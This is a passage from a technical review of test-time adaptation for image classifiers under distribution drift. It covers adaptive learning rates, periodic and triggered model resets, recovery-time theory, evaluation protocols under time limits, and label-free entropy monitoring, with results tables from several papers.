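|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–4 | 65.2 | 38.9 | 70.4 | 74.6 |
| 2–10 | 65.2 | 40.4 | 69.3 | 73.1 |
| 5–25 | 65.2 | 42.7 | 67.4 | 69.4 |

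The gains shrink as more classes appear in a batch. On EuroSAT, which has only ten classes, MOON's accuracy fell to 42.9 percent when batches contained at least five of them, compared with 48.3 percent for unadapted CLIP. MOON favors a few classes, which hurts its accuracy when most classes are present.

The 2026 study suggests that CLIP's broad knowledge of classes prevents collapse, but this knowledge is not enough, since TransCLIP uses the same model and falls more than 20 points below the unadapted version. In the study's own experiments, accuracy also eventually fell to about 3 percent when a method that normally resets for each image kept its parameter changes. The stability of most CLIP methods therefore seems to depend partly on how little they let past inputs change the model.

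Pretraining also does not remove the loss from corruption. Unadapted CLIP scored 66.7 percent on clean ImageNet images and 25.5 percent on corrupted ones. The best method in the corruption experiments, which trains the normalization layers on selected inputs, reached 35.0 percent, recovering less than a quarter of the loss. Those experiments did not include StatA or MOON. Both start from CLIP's own predictions, which could be a serious weakness on foggy images. If CLIP labels most of the boars in a batch as deer, the similarity between the pictures will make both methods more likely to mislabel the rest.

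## Setting the adaptation rate and deciding when to reset

Choosing a learning rate involves the same trade-off as choosing the length of an averaging window. A low rate makes the model lag behind the drift, and a high rate makes it fit noise.

Lag and noise can be calculated in a simple case. Suppose that the best value of a parameter moves by r per step, and that each update moves the parameter a fraction η of the way toward an estimate with standard error s. The parameter then trails the best value by r/η, and noise adds a variance of about ηs²/2. The expected squared error is

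(r/η)² + ηs²/2

which is smallest when η = (4r²/s²)^(1/3). If r is 0.001 and s is 0.2, the best η is about 0.046. Drift eight times as fast would call for a rate four times as high. After a sudden jump, a rate of 0.046 takes about 15 steps to make up half the distance, so a rate that suits slow drift is poor just after an abrupt change.

With self-training, errors in the pseudo-labels also build up, so averaging cannot remove their effect. A rate that is harmless for 100 steps may therefore ruin the model over 10,000. An engineer can vary the rate or occasionally restore the source model.

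### How Fed-ADE sets the rate

ATLAS runs a pool of models with different step sizes. Fed-ADE, the federated method from Park and colleagues, keeps one model on each device and changes its learning rate at every step:

1. Average the predicted probabilities over the current batch to get a vector q_t.
2. Scale each image's feature vector to length one, and average the results to get z_t.
3. Measure how far both averages have turned since the previous step: D_pred = 1 − cos(q_(t−1), q_t) and D_feat = ½[1 − cos(z_(t−1), z_t)].
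4. Average the two distances to get D_t, which lies between 0 and 1.
5. Set the learning rate to η_t = η_min + (η_max − η_min) · D_t.

For images, η_min is 0.000005 and η_max is 0.0001. The device then trains on the same kind of loss as UOGD, using source examples reweighted to the BBSE estimate of the priors. The server averages the participating devices' feature layers and sends the averaged layers back. Each device keeps its own final layers and trains them once more on top of the shared features.

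The main experiments used 100 devices, 100 time steps and the four schedules described earlier. One device in ten took part in each communication round. The table shows average accuracy in percent. The fixed rates are 0.000005 (low), 0.00001 (middle) and 0.0001 (high), and everything else is the same as in Fed-ADE.

| Stream | FTH | ATLAS | Low | Middle | High | Fed-ADE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
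| CIFAR-10, priors, linear | 31.4 | 36.5 | 70.6 | 70.8 | 63.8 | 73.8 |
| CIFAR-10, priors, sine | 40.3 | 43.7 | 69.4 | 70.5 | 64.3 | 73.6 |
| CIFAR-10, priors, square | 31.7 | 32.3 | 72.8 | 71.6 | 70.6 | 72.2 |
| CIFAR-10, priors, Bernoulli | 30.6 | 32.7 | 68.3 | 71.8 | 70.0 | 72.9 |
| CIFAR-10-C, severity, linear | 23.7 | 13.9 | 63.4 | 63.9 | 40.6 | 64.4 |
| CIFAR-10-C, severity, sine | 22.9 | 13.2 | 63.5 | 63.7 | 38.1 | 64.8 |
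| CIFAR-10-C, severity, square | 23.8 | 14.1 | 62.7 | 64.5 | 39.6 | 65.4 |
| CIFAR-10-C, severity, Bernoulli | 23.6 | 14.2 | 64.1 | 64.4 | 40.8 | 65.8 |

Most of Fed-ADE's benefit comes from avoiding a bad fixed rate. Under linear severity drift, it beat the high fixed rate by 23.8 points but the middle one by only 0.5. Under the square schedule for priors, the low fixed rate beat Fed-ADE by 0.6 points, although a variable rate should help most when priors switch abruptly. Avoiding a bad rate is still valuable because nobody knows the best one in advance. Park and colleagues ran LAMA, a test of factual knowledge, with a three-billion-parameter language model on five devices. The high rate scored between 20 and 27 percent, the middle rate about 95 and Fed-ADE about 96.

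The comparison with FTH and ATLAS shows little about learning rates, because both ran on each device alone, without the shared training that Fed-ADE and its fixed-rate versions received. ATLAS reached only 36.5 percent accuracy on uncorrupted CIFAR-10 images under linear drift, whereas Bai and colleagues reported about 84 percent for it under the same schedule in their own setup. On CIFAR-10-C, both methods also corrected for changes in class priors that had not happened.

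### What the changing rate responds to

Cosine distance is much more sensitive to abrupt changes than to gradual ones, because for small changes it grows with the square of the change. A switch from ten equally common classes to a single class has a prior variation of 1.8. If the switch happens in one step, the cosine distance between the old and new shares is 0.68. If the shares change evenly over 100 steps, the 100 distances add up to only 0.012.

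Random variation between batches can easily hide such small distances. Two batches of 32 images from ten equally common classes differ by about 0.22 on average, even if every prediction is certain and correct. Without counting any change in the features, Fed-ADE's settings turn this difference into a learning rate of about 0.000015. A jump to a single class raises the rate to about 0.000037. Most of the range up to 0.0001 would go unused, which may be why Fed-ADE often performs much like the fixed middle rate.

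Removing either signal lowered accuracy. Under linear drift in the priors, accuracy was 73.8 percent with both signals, 73.1 without the feature signal and 71.3 without the prediction signal. Under linear severity drift, removing either one lowered accuracy by at most 0.4 percentage points. Replacing cosine distance with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which has no upper limit, reduced accuracy under linear prior drift to 63.2 percent.

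Fed-ADE's loss is a more serious weakness under corruption because it uses only source examples. Corrupted images can affect training only through the estimated priors and the learning rate. When fog arrives, the model's predictions change, so the device raises its learning rate and takes larger training steps on clear images, weighted by priors that BBSE may have estimated wrongly. This would explain why the high rate did so badly on CIFAR-10-C. The best rate there might even be zero, but the published comparison doesn't include an unadapted model. Park and colleagues also scored each batch after the model had adapted to it, which is more lenient than scoring it before.

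The theory behind the method has two gaps. First, Park and colleagues prove only that each cosine distance is no larger than the corresponding change in shares. This does not establish their statement that the summed distances approximate the prior variation, apart from calibration errors, and the example of the gradual switch contradicts that statement. Second, their bound on dynamic regret, which is of the same order as the one for ATLAS, applies to a constant learning rate tuned to the total drift. Setting η_min below this rate and η_max above it does not ensure that the rule will select that rate.

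Fed-ADE's results support using a moderate learning rate, or a narrow range of rates. They do not show that the rule can follow simultaneous drift in class priors and corruption severity, because the two never drifted together in these experiments.

### Periodic resets on long streams

Errors may keep accumulating even at a well-chosen rate. In 2023, Press and colleagues tested for this on CCC, whose runs of 7.5 million images blend one corruption smoothly into the next. They counted a method as collapsed if its accuracy fell below that of the unadapted model. They proposed RDumb, which trains with ETA's filtered entropy loss and restores the source parameters every 1,000 batches of 64 images.

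The table shows accuracy in percent for a ResNet-50 on the three difficulty levels.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 34.1 | 17.3 | 1.5 |
| Re-estimated normalization | 42.6 | 27.9 | 6.8 |
| Tent | 3.9 | 1.4 | 0.5 |
| CoTTA | 14.9 | 7.7 | 1.1 |
| ETA | 41.4 | 1.1 | 0.2 |
| EATA | 48.2 | 35.4 | 8.7 |
| RDumb | 49.3 | 38.9 | 9.6 |

Tent and CoTTA collapsed on all three versions of CCC, despite CoTTA's random restoration of weights. ETA had seemed stable on a stream of 750,000 images but collapsed on the medium and hard versions. Re-estimated normalization cannot deteriorate this way because it uses only the current batch. EATA's penalty on parameter changes protected the ResNet-50 but not a vision transformer, which scored 38.5 percent on the medium version, compared with 42.0 without adaptation and 50.2 with RDumb.

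RDumb can also perform worse than no adaptation. On the hard version, a Swin transformer, one of the nine networks that Press and colleagues tested, scored 8.0 percent with RDumb and 9.3 percent without adaptation.

Frequent resets are affordable because ETA adapts quickly. On the four extra corruption types, it reached its highest accuracy after about 200 batches and then declined more slowly than it had risen. Press and colleagues used those types to choose the interval between resets:

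| Batches between resets | 125 | 250 | 500 | 1,000 | 1,500 | 2,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (%) | 42.1 | 44.4 | 46.0 | 46.7 | 46.5 | 46.4 |

Resetting twice as often as necessary lowered accuracy by 0.7 points, while resetting half as often as necessary lowered it by 0.3. An engineer who is unsure of the right interval should therefore choose a longer one, at least for a method that deteriorates this slowly. The size of the weights doesn't help in timing a reset, because they grew throughout adaptation and grew sharply only after accuracy had collapsed.

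### What a reset discards

A full reset undoes all changes made by training, which in RDumb are changes to the scales and shifts of the normalization layers. The network still computes normalization statistics from each batch, so its accuracy falls back to that of re-estimated normalization (27.9 percent on the medium version) rather than that of the unadapted model (17.3 percent).

A reset can still lower accuracy sharply in the short run. *When and Where to Reset Matters for Long-Term Test-Time Adaptation* (Lim, Hwang and Lee, 2026) compares RDumb's accuracy over the ten batches before and after each reset on the hard version of CCC. About 60 percent of the resets raised accuracy, by 4.3 points on average. The rest lowered it by 11.6 points, and the model then needed 214 batches on average to recover. On average, resets therefore lowered accuracy by about two points in the short run. They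 still helped over the whole stream, where ETA without resets scored 0.3 percent and RDumb scored 9.8 percent.

### Resets triggered by drift

A fixed schedule may restore the source model just after it has adapted well, or leave a collapsing model running for hundreds of batches. Mishra (2026), in *RDumb++*, replaces the schedule with a test for sudden changes in the model's predictions. The method keeps a running mean μ and standard deviation σ of the prediction entropy H, and resets when

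|H − μ| / σ > k

A second version applies the same test to the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the current prediction and a running reference. Either test can trigger a full reset or a soft one, which moves the parameters part of the way back to θ_0: θ ← λθ_0 + (1 − λ)θ.

Mishra tested these versions on the medium version of CCC, with one million images per stream. The table shows percent accuracy at three speeds, each given as the number of images between small changes in severity.

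| Method | 1,000 (fastest) | 2,000 | 5,000 (slowest) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 15.8 | 17.2 | 17.5 | 16.8 |
| RDumb | 37.4 | 42.7 | 44.7 | 41.6 |
| Entropy trigger, full reset | 43.1 | 44.3 | 45.2 | 44.2 |
| Divergence trigger, full reset | 42.7 | 43.5 | 45.0 | 43.8 |
| Entropy trigger, soft reset | 40.2 | 40.6 | 44.3 | 41.7 |
| Divergence trigger, soft reset | 43.4 | 37.8 | 43.8 | 41.7 |

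The full resets beat RDumb by an average of 2.1 to 2.6 points, less than the 3 to 5 points reported in the paper's text. With the entropy trigger, the gain was 5.7 points at the fastest speed and 0.5 at the slowest. Soft resets were no better than RDumb overall.

The threshold k had a large effect. Accuracy was 43.5 percent at k = 2, 44.2 at 2.5 and 42.8 at 3, so choosing 3 would have lost more than half of the gain over RDumb. The best setting's score equals the average in the main results, which suggests that Mishra chose k on the test streams. RDumb's reset interval was chosen on separate corruptions, so some of the gain may come from tuning k on those streams.

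A threshold also produces false alarms at some rate. If the entropies were independent and normally distributed, they would cross a threshold of 2.5 standard deviations about once in 80 steps even without drift. Resets that frequent would often interrupt ETA's adaptation, which takes about 200 batches to complete. Mishra does not report how often resets occurred, so it is unclear whether the improvement came from better timing or from a different average interval between resets.

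This kind of trigger is poorly suited to slow drift. As a lens gradually gets dirtier, the running mean rises with the entropy, and the difference between them may never reach the threshold. A slow collapse could go undetected for the same reason.

### Resetting only part of the network

Lim and colleagues' method, Adaptive and Selective Reset (ASR), looks for predictions that are becoming concentrated in fewer classes and restores only some of the layers:

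1. Average the class scores over the batch and convert the average to probabilities p.
2. Compute the concentration, Σ_c p_c log p_c, which rises as fewer classes dominate.
3. Reset if the concentration is above its running average. The running average starts at a high value, which prevents resets before the model has had time to adapt.
4. Restore the layers closest to the output first, and restore more of them if the concentration is further above average. In a network with 15 layers, a reset of half the network restores the last eight.
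5. Keep an average of the parameters from before each reset, and penalize later departures from it, especially for parameters with high Fisher information.

The last layers come first because wrong labels tend to damage them earliest. The method also compares the adapted model's labels with the source model's. When the two models disagree more often, it strengthens the penalty and updates the running average more slowly.

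Lim and colleagues added these resets to several existing methods. The table shows percent accuracy for ROID on a ResNet-50. The recurring stream repeats four corruptions 20 times, and the unadapted model scores below 10 percent on each of them.

| Method | Easy | Medium | Hard | Recurring, first pass | Recurring, last pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 33.9 | 16.9 | 1.3 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
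| ROID | 49.9 | 40.5 | 12.5 | 35.3 | 38.0 |
| ROID with periodic resets | 49.7 | 40.1 | 15.4 | 35.6 | 35.8 |
| ROID with ASR | 51.4 | 42.8 | 22.2 | 35.7 | 43.0 |

Periodic resets slightly lowered ROID's accuracy on the easy and medium versions, where it was already stable. On the recurring stream, the resets removed nearly all of the improvement between the first and last passes, while ASR allowed the model to keep improving.

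Accuracy depended on both when resets happened and how much of the network they restored. In tests on one stream per difficulty level, the full method averaged 38.3 percent accuracy, compared with 35.9 when resets came at a fixed interval and 35.4 when each reset restored the whole network. Removing the penalty that recovers earlier parameters lowered accuracy by only 0.5 points. With ASR, about 38 percent of resets still lowered accuracy, but by 2.5 points on average instead of 11.6, and recovery took 32 batches instead of 214. ASR increased ROID's processing time per batch from 0.125 to 0.200 seconds.

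A vision transformer with REM outperformed ROID with ASR on the easy and medium versions, scoring 66.2 and 58.0 percent against 61.5 and 53.6. On the hard version, REM fell to 11.0 percent, below the unadapted model's 14.8, while ROID with ASR scored 28.1.

Like the inequity measure, this trigger can give a false alarm during a run of one class. Lim and colleagues argue that these false alarms do little harm, because training on a skewed batch would bias the model anyway. On an ImageNet-C stream with strong temporal label correlation but no lasting change in the priors, ROID scored 48.3 percent alone and 49.1 with ASR, about the same gain as on a shuffled stream. ASR already runs the source model alongside the adapted one, so an engineer could screen out false alarms by comparing the two models' predicted classes, as described earlier.

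### How fast recovery can be

Zhou and colleagues (2026) analyze how long a model must perform badly after a shift. They define recovery complexity, τ(ε, δ), as the number of steps after which the probability of an extra loss above ε stays at or below δ. This extra loss is measured against the nearby parameters that minimize the unsupervised loss, and those parameters may themselves classify badly.

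The analysis rests on four assumptions:

- The gradient of the unsupervised loss, ∇ψ, points broadly in the same direction as that of the true loss, ∇ℓ. Formally, ⟨∇ψ, ∇ℓ⟩ ≥ α‖∇ℓ‖² − ζ, where α measures the strength of the agreement and ζ allows for some error.
- Near the source parameters, the unsupervised loss is strongly convex, and both losses are smooth with bounded gradients and noise. The model's parameters never leave this neighborhood.
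- The total change in the input and label distribution is finite, and no single step exceeds a set size.
- The dependence between inputs fades geometrically with time.

For a fixed learning rate η, the proof bounds the expected extra loss t steps after a shift by

(1 − 2ηαμ)^(t−1) · E_1 + ζ/(2αμ) + (Lη / 4αμ) · (G² + σ²C/B)

Here E_1 is the extra loss right after the shift, μ and L describe the curvature of the losses, G bounds the gradient, and σ² measures the gradient noise. B is the batch size, and C is the correlation factor that reduces the effective batch size. A higher learning rate shrinks the first term faster but enlarges the third. The middle term comes from the flawed unsupervised signal, and no learning rate can remove it.

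With a suitable rate and a small enough ζ, the recovery time is at most of order

C / (Bα²ε) · log((Δ + ε)/ε)

where Δ bounds the size of the shift. When ζ is zero, no method that relies on such noisy gradients can do better than order C/(Bα²ε), so only the logarithm separates the two bounds. Doubling the batch size halves the recovery time, and doubling α cuts it to a quarter. In a one-parameter simulation, raising α from 0.1 to 0.2 reduced the recovery time from 77 steps to 19.

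Zhou and colleagues then extend the result to a whole stream. If conditions change K times in T steps and the model recovers from each change within τ steps, the fraction of time with an extra loss above the target is at most

δ + (K + 1)τ / T

If recovery takes 200 steps, about as long as ETA takes to adapt, and δ is 0.05, the bound is 25 percent for nine shifts in 10,000 steps. For the square schedule's 199 switches, the bound exceeds 100 percent and is therefore uninformative.

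The formula covers gradual drift because the proof divides the stream into stretches of nearly constant conditions. The size allowed for a shift must be at least twice the largest single-step change, and the error target must exceed an amount proportional to that size. As stated, the guarantee is therefore loose for streams with large jumps. It also assumes, without proof, that recovery takes at most τ steps on each stretch.

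Experiments on ImageNet-C show that Tent can lower accuracy when the first assumption fails. Zhou and colleagues used true labels to measure α as they lengthened the runs of same-class images in the stream. Between a shuffled stream and the one with the longest runs, α fell from 0.17 to −0.03, and Tent's effect on accuracy went from a gain of 14.7 points to a loss of 12.7 points.

The theory does not cover the slow collapse seen on CCC, because it assumes the parameters stay near their source values. Resets help keep them there, but the analysis is for a fixed learning rate without resets.

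### How often to reset under each kind of drift

A simple model gives a starting point for the interval between resets. Suppose each reset lowers accuracy by a total of c points, summed over the steps until the model recovers, and accumulated errors lower it by a further g points with each step since the last reset. With N steps between resets, the average loss per step is c/N + gN/2, which is smallest when N = √(2c/g). If errors accumulate four times as fast, the best interval is half as long.

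Under linear drift, the adaptation from the previous step is nearly right for the next one, so accumulated error is the only reason to discard it. Resets should be rare for a stable method. For a method like ETA, an interval of about 1,000 batches is a reasonable first choice. Mishra's 0.5-point gain at the slowest speed suggests that a trigger based on sudden changes adds little here. ASR's trigger may do better because it requires no minimum change, so even a slow rise in concentration can set it off.

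When drift is periodic, it is better to keep what the model has learned, because the same conditions will return. Resetting at every switch is especially wasteful if the switches come faster than the model can adapt. For example, a model that needs 200 steps to adapt would never finish under a square schedule that switches every 50 steps. A partial reset, or a stored set of parameters for each recurring condition, is more suitable.

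After an abrupt change in conditions, a single reset can help if the old adaptation is worse than none, the reset comes soon after the change, and the new conditions last much longer than the recovery. A fixed schedule rarely meets these requirements when the changes are irregular. When Lim and colleagues randomly varied the duration of corruptions on the hard version of CCC, ROID scored 16.5 percent alone, 16.0 percent with periodic resets and 21.6 percent with ASR. Waiting too long to reset can also reduce accuracy. On the recurring stream, delaying ASR's resets until the concentration was 0.01 above its running average lowered ROID's accuracy from 41.6 to 38.1 percent, because the method had by then stored damaged parameters for later use.

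If only the class priors have changed, the system should update its estimate of the priors and leave the network unchanged, because restoring the network does not address the cause. The exception is when a skewed stream has already damaged the network.

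## Testing before deployment and monitoring afterwards

The best learning rate and reset rule depend on the stream, so an engineer has to test the complete system on streams like those expected in deployment. The saved streams described earlier, which have separate schedules for priors and corruption severity, can be used for these tests.

### A test protocol

1. Fix the learning rate, reset rule, window length and batch size before running any test stream.
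2. For each batch, record the predictions first and train the model afterwards.
3. Run five systems on the same streams: the source model alone, the source model with estimated priors, the source model with the true priors, the full method, and the full method with the true priors.
4. Add a stream without any drift.
5. Plot accuracy over short windows, and report each class's recall and the worst window.
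6. Repeat with new seeds and new class orders, and count the runs that collapse.

The order in step 2 matters most just after an abrupt change, when a model adapted to the old conditions has to classify the first new batch. Scoring the batch after training on it hides part of the drop in accuracy. A method may still use the batch's unlabeled inputs to make its predictions, as methods that re-estimate normalization statistics do.

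The comparisons in step 3 help locate a fault. If the full method does no better than prior correction alone, adapting the network has not helped. If using the true priors raises accuracy sharply, the prior estimates are poor. If the full method performs worse than the source model even with the true priors, the fault is in the adapted network or its calibration.

Testing an adaptation method on a stream without drift can reveal damage that accuracy does not measure. Bar, Shaer and Romano (2024), in *Protected Test-Time Adaptation via Online Entropy Matching*, ran several methods on clean ImageNet images. Tent lowered a ResNet-50's accuracy only from 79.95 to 79.63 percent, but the average gap between the model's confidence and its accuracy grew from 2.4 to 8.9 points. A prior correction that used those probabilities would work less well.

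The windows over which accuracy is measured should be shorter than the time between changes, or each failure will be averaged with the recovery after it. Accuracy in the worst window is low partly by chance. With 640 images per window and a constant accuracy of 80 percent, the standard error is 1.6 points, and the worst of 100 windows will score about 76 percent on average. Accuracy in the worst window should therefore be compared with the source model's accuracy in the same window.

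Differences between seeds can be as large as the gains being tested. On the Yearbook portraits, Schirmer and colleagues reported a 4.2-point gain for STAD, but the source model's accuracy had a spread of 4.2 points across three training runs. Estimating the risk of collapse takes even more runs. If none of ten runs collapses, the chance of collapse could still be as high as 26 percent, at 95 percent confidence.

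### Choosing settings without test labels

A researcher who tries 20 learning rates on a labeled test stream and reports the best one has used labels that a deployed system will not have. Some of the reported gain is luck, and the chosen rate may suit only that stream. Bar and colleagues, for example, tuned CoTTA's learning rate on short streams that ran through all 15 corruptions. On longer streams with a single corruption, CoTTA then scored 23.9 percent with a ResNet-50, compared with 31.4 percent without adaptation. They attribute its poor results on the longer streams to the tuning.

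Choosing settings without labels requires a substitute for accuracy, such as low entropy or consistent predictions on altered copies of an image. *Realistic Evaluation of Test-Time Adaptation Algorithms* (2024) compared such substitutes with a choice based on the true labels. Consistency could find settings close to the best. But when the researchers repeated the test data ten times to make the streams longer, some substitutes did worse relative to the label-based choice, most visibly consistency.

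They also found that a substitute metric fails if the adaptation method already optimizes it. Tent, for example, minimizes entropy, so choosing the run with the lowest entropy could select a collapsed model.

Tuning on labeled source images with simulated drift is safer. The drift should use the four reserved corruption types and several combinations of prior and severity schedules. The engineer can then choose the setting whose worst result across the validation streams is best, and keep it fixed for the final test. The validation streams should be about as long as the intended deployment, so that slow failures can appear.

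### Streams in natural time order

Simulated schedules let testers control when conditions change, but they use a fixed set of images and corrupt them by formula. Wild-Time, a collection of datasets arranged by date, contains natural changes. Schirmer and colleagues tested established methods on two of its datasets, Yearbook and the satellite images of FMoW-Time, and found that a method's performance on corrupted images poorly predicts its performance under natural drift.

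The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, relative to the source model on shuffled images. In the CIFAR-10-C column, corruption severity rises from 1 to 5. CIFAR-10.1 contains newly collected photographs of the CIFAR-10 classes, without added corruption. SHOT trains the model to make individual predictions that are confident but, on average, spread over the classes. T3A recomputes each class's typical features from the test images.

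| Method | CIFAR-10-C | CIFAR-10.1 | Yearbook | EVIS | FMoW-Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tent | +14.1 | −1.5 | +3.2 | −10.9 | −1.1 |
| SHOT | +13.2 | −1.8 | +3.9 | −10.7 | −0.9 |
| SAR | +12.0 | −1.8 | +3.2 | −10.8 | −1.1 |
| T3A | +1.5 | 0.0 | +2.2 | +1.0 | −2.2 |

The three methods that gained most on corrupted images lost about 11 points on EVIS, a dataset of electronics and vehicle pictures, even with tuned settings. New normalization statistics can partly correct for noise and blur, but they give the network no information about what a phone from 2020 looks like.

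Schedules built from input corruptions leave out changes in what the members of a class look like. They also usually apply the same change to all classes at once, although the appearance of phones, for example, may change faster than that of cars. These tests also do not cover natural changes in class priors, because the order of the classes was artificial. The locomotion data keep the natural order but cover only 11 days.

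The closest substitute for a deployment is a replay of labeled records from the same site in the order they arrived. An ecologist with a year of camera-trap pictures could train on the first months, choose the settings on the next few, and test on the rest without shuffling. This preserves how the herds, the seasons and the condition of the lens changed together, but it covers only that year's changes.

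### Accuracy under a time limit

Researchers usually let a method finish adapting before they supply the next batch. In 2023, *Revisiting Test Time Adaptation under Online Evaluation* proposed a stream that runs at a constant speed, with a new batch arriving in the time the source model takes to classify one. A method that needs three times as long can adapt to only every third batch. For a method such as Tent, the most recently adapted model classifies the other batches without further training.

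The table shows the error in percent for a ResNet-50 on single corruptions from ImageNet-C at severity 5.

| Method | No time limit | Constant-speed stream |
|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 82.0 | 82.0 |
| Re-estimated normalization | 68.5 | 68.5 |
| CoTTA | 61.5 | 68.0 |
| SHOT | 59.9 | 59.1 |
| Tent | 57.3 | 61.6 |
| SAR | 56.2 | 63.4 |
| EATA | 52.0 | 55.6 |

CoTTA's lead over re-estimated normalization shrank from 7.0 to 0.5 points, and SAR fell behind the simpler Tent. EATA remained the best of these methods. The penalty is mild because every image still receives a prediction.

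Sreeram, Kwon and Mascolo (2026), in *Tempora*, removed that safety net and measured time in milliseconds. They tested three kinds of limit:

- **Fixed arrival rate:** Batches arrive at regular intervals, and the system can hold one batch while it works on another. If a newer batch displaces the waiting one, the displaced batch gets no prediction and counts as wrong.
- **Waiting penalty:** A user submits each batch after receiving the previous answer. The value of a correct answer declines with the delay, and halves when the total wait reaches a set threshold.
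- **Total budget:** Adaptation may use a fixed number of extra seconds per corruption, after which the model stays frozen.

When batches arrive at a fixed rate, the score is the share of batches served multiplied by the accuracy on those batches. A method that serves half of the batches therefore needs twice the source model's accuracy to match its score. The table shows the tightest case, in which batches arrive every 39.9 milliseconds, slightly longer than the source model needs to process one.

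| Method | Accuracy without limit (%) | Time per batch (ms) | Batches served (%) | Score (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unadapted | 18.2 | 38.7 | 100 | 18.2 |
| LAME | 17.4 | 40.3 | 98.8 | 17.3 |
| NEO | 22.1 | 38.8 | 100 | 22.1 |
| Re-estimated normalization | 31.7 | 41.1 | 97.2 | 30.8 |
| Tent | 42.9 | 97.1 | 41.2 | 16.6 |
| SAR | 44.1 | 195.2 | 20.6 | 7.8 |

When batches arrived a quarter as often, Tent recovered its full 42.9 percent and SAR reached 35.5.

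Sreeram and colleagues evaluated each method 240 times on a ResNet-50, testing 16 conditions (five arrival rates, five waiting thresholds and six budgets) on each of 15 corruptions. LAME scored below the source model in all 240 evaluations, SAR in 109, Tent in 63 and NEO in none. The researchers shuffled the images, restarted the methods for each corruption, and used default settings and a single seed.

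Sreeram and colleagues acknowledge that shuffling largely explains LAME's result, because LAME benefits when neighboring images share a class. Even without a time limit, it did worse than the source model on all 15 corruptions, so the 16 time settings mostly repeated the same 15 losses.

SAR and Tent beat the source model on every corruption when time was unlimited, so their failures come from the time limits. However, 54 percent of Tent's failures and 41 percent of SAR's occurred under a total time budget, where the standard code for these methods made the results worse by discarding the source normalization statistics. With a budget of one second, the model stopped adapting after 7 to 18 batches, before it had collected usable new statistics, and its accuracy fell to 0.1 percent. ETA had the same problem, and keeping the source statistics raised its score on images with changed brightness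 from 1.6 to 66.5 percent.

An engineer should set the time limit to match the deployment. A camera trap that records ten pictures an hour has six minutes to process each one, so battery life matters more than speed. In a busy video system, missed batches also raise the best learning rate. A method that trains on one batch in five faces five times as much drift between updates, so by the earlier formula its best rate is nearly three times as high.

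### Monitoring entropy without labels

After deployment, an operator without labels can still test whether the model's uncertainty has changed. Bar and colleagues do this with a betting game:

1. Before deployment, compute the entropy of the source model's predictions on held-out source images, which need no labels.
2. For each new image, find the fraction u of those source entropies that are no higher than its own. If nothing has changed, u is spread evenly between 0 and 1 and averages 0.5.
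3. Start with a wealth S of 1, and after each image replace it with S · [1 + ε(u − 0.5)].
4. Choose the bet ε, between −2 and 2, from earlier images only. A positive ε wins when the model is less certain than usual.

If the new entropies are independent draws from the source distribution, no betting strategy can make the wealth grow on average. By Ville's inequality, the probability that the wealth ever reaches 1/α is at most α. An alarm set to sound at a wealth of 100 therefore has at most a 1 percent chance of ever sounding falsely, however long the stream runs.

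Smaller changes take much longer to trigger an alarm. If the average of u rises from 0.5 to 0.6, the wealth under the best bet reaches 100 after about 75 images. If the average rises only to 0.52, this takes about 1,900 images, or eight days at ten images an hour. Lost bets during a long period without change can leave the wealth far below 1, which delays the alarm further. Restarting the test every month limits this delay but raises the false-alarm probability over a year to as much as 12 percent.

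In Bar and colleagues' experiments, the wealth stayed below 1 on clean images. Under the mildest change in brightness, it grew to as much as 10²⁰⁰ for an unadapted ResNet-50.

Their adaptation method, POEM, uses the same bets to set a target entropy for each image. It replaces the image's entropy rank u with ½εu² + (1 − ε/2)u and looks up the source entropy at the new rank. With ε = 1, an image at the 80th percentile gets a target at the 72nd. POEM then trains the normalization layers toward the target, so it stops changing them once the entropies resemble those on source data. On single corruptions at severity 5, a vision transformer scored 51.7 percent without adaptation, 64.1 with EATA and 67.4 with POEM.

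POEM hardly changed either network on clean images, but with a ResNet-50 it was less accurate than the source model on four of the 15 corruptions, including snow, where accuracy dropped from 40.3 to 21.6 percent. An adapted model can match the source entropies and still assign the wrong labels, so the absence of an alarm does not establish that its accuracy has recovered.

Drift in the class priors can also set off the alarm. Suppose u averages 0.4 for deer and 0.6 for boar, which were equally common in training. If deer rise to 80 percent of the pictures, the overall average falls to 0.44, and the best bet raises an alarm after about 210 clean images. The same prior drift can hide a corruption. If fog also raises u by 0.06 for both species, the average returns to 0.5 and this bet no longer wins on average. A lingering herd can also cause an alarm, because the entropies are then no longer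 independent.

Bar and colleagues acknowledge that label shift could trigger unnecessary adaptation. As one remedy, they suggest reweighting the source entropies by the ratio of current to training priors. In the example, the reference would then be 80 percent deer, and only a change in appearance would move u away from its expected average. But the operator would have to estimate the current priors. Corruption can distort that estimate, and errors in it would void the guarantee.

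### When labels are worth buying

With labels for a random sample of pictures, the operator can make a similar bet on the error rate itself. Suppose the operator tolerates an error rate of 20 percent and wants to detect a rise to 35 percent. The wealth starts at 1 and is multiplied by 1.75 for each wrong prediction and by 0.8125 for each right one. While the error rate stays at or below 20 percent, the wealth has at most a 1 percent chance of ever reaching 100. At an error rate of 35 percent, it takes about 75 labels to reach 100. Detecting a rise to only 25 percent would take about 620 labels, even with the best multipliers for that rate.

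This test works for an adapting model under any mixture of prior drift and corruption, because it makes no assumption about what changed. The operator must save each prediction when the model makes it and choose the pictures to label at random. The labels also show the current class shares and recalls, so buying a few dozen after an entropy alarm is a sensible first step.

Labels can also train the model. In *WISE-ATTA*, Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer (2026) studied how to allocate them when only some batches can receive one. Their method counts the confident predictions in each batch of 64 images and requests a label when the count is high compared with recent batches. If it is using labels more slowly than the budget allows, it accepts a lower count. It then selects the image in that batch whose predicted probabilities differ most from those of a slowly averaged copy of the model. The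 model trains on that label while also minimizing the usual entropy loss.

On a sequence of 15 corruptions, a ResNet-50 had an error rate of 56.9 percent with ETA, which uses no labels. It was 54.2 percent with one label for every two batches and 53.3 percent with one for every batch. The smaller number of labels prevents about 3.5 errors per label, but doubling it prevents only about 1.2 errors per additional label. If a label costs twice as much as a classification error, the smaller number is therefore worth paying for, but the additional labels are not.

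The benefit of labeling can look larger against a weak baseline. On ImageNet-R, which contains artistic renditions of the ImageNet classes, labeling one image in every fifth batch lowered the error from 58.0 to 53.9 percent. On the sketches of ImageNet-K, the same amount of labeling lowered a vision transformer's error from 66.8 to 59.1 percent. But ETA reached 54.0 and 59.4 percent on these tests without labels, so an operator should try a better label-free method before paying for annotation. Labeling three batches in five gave nearly the full benefit of labeling every batch.

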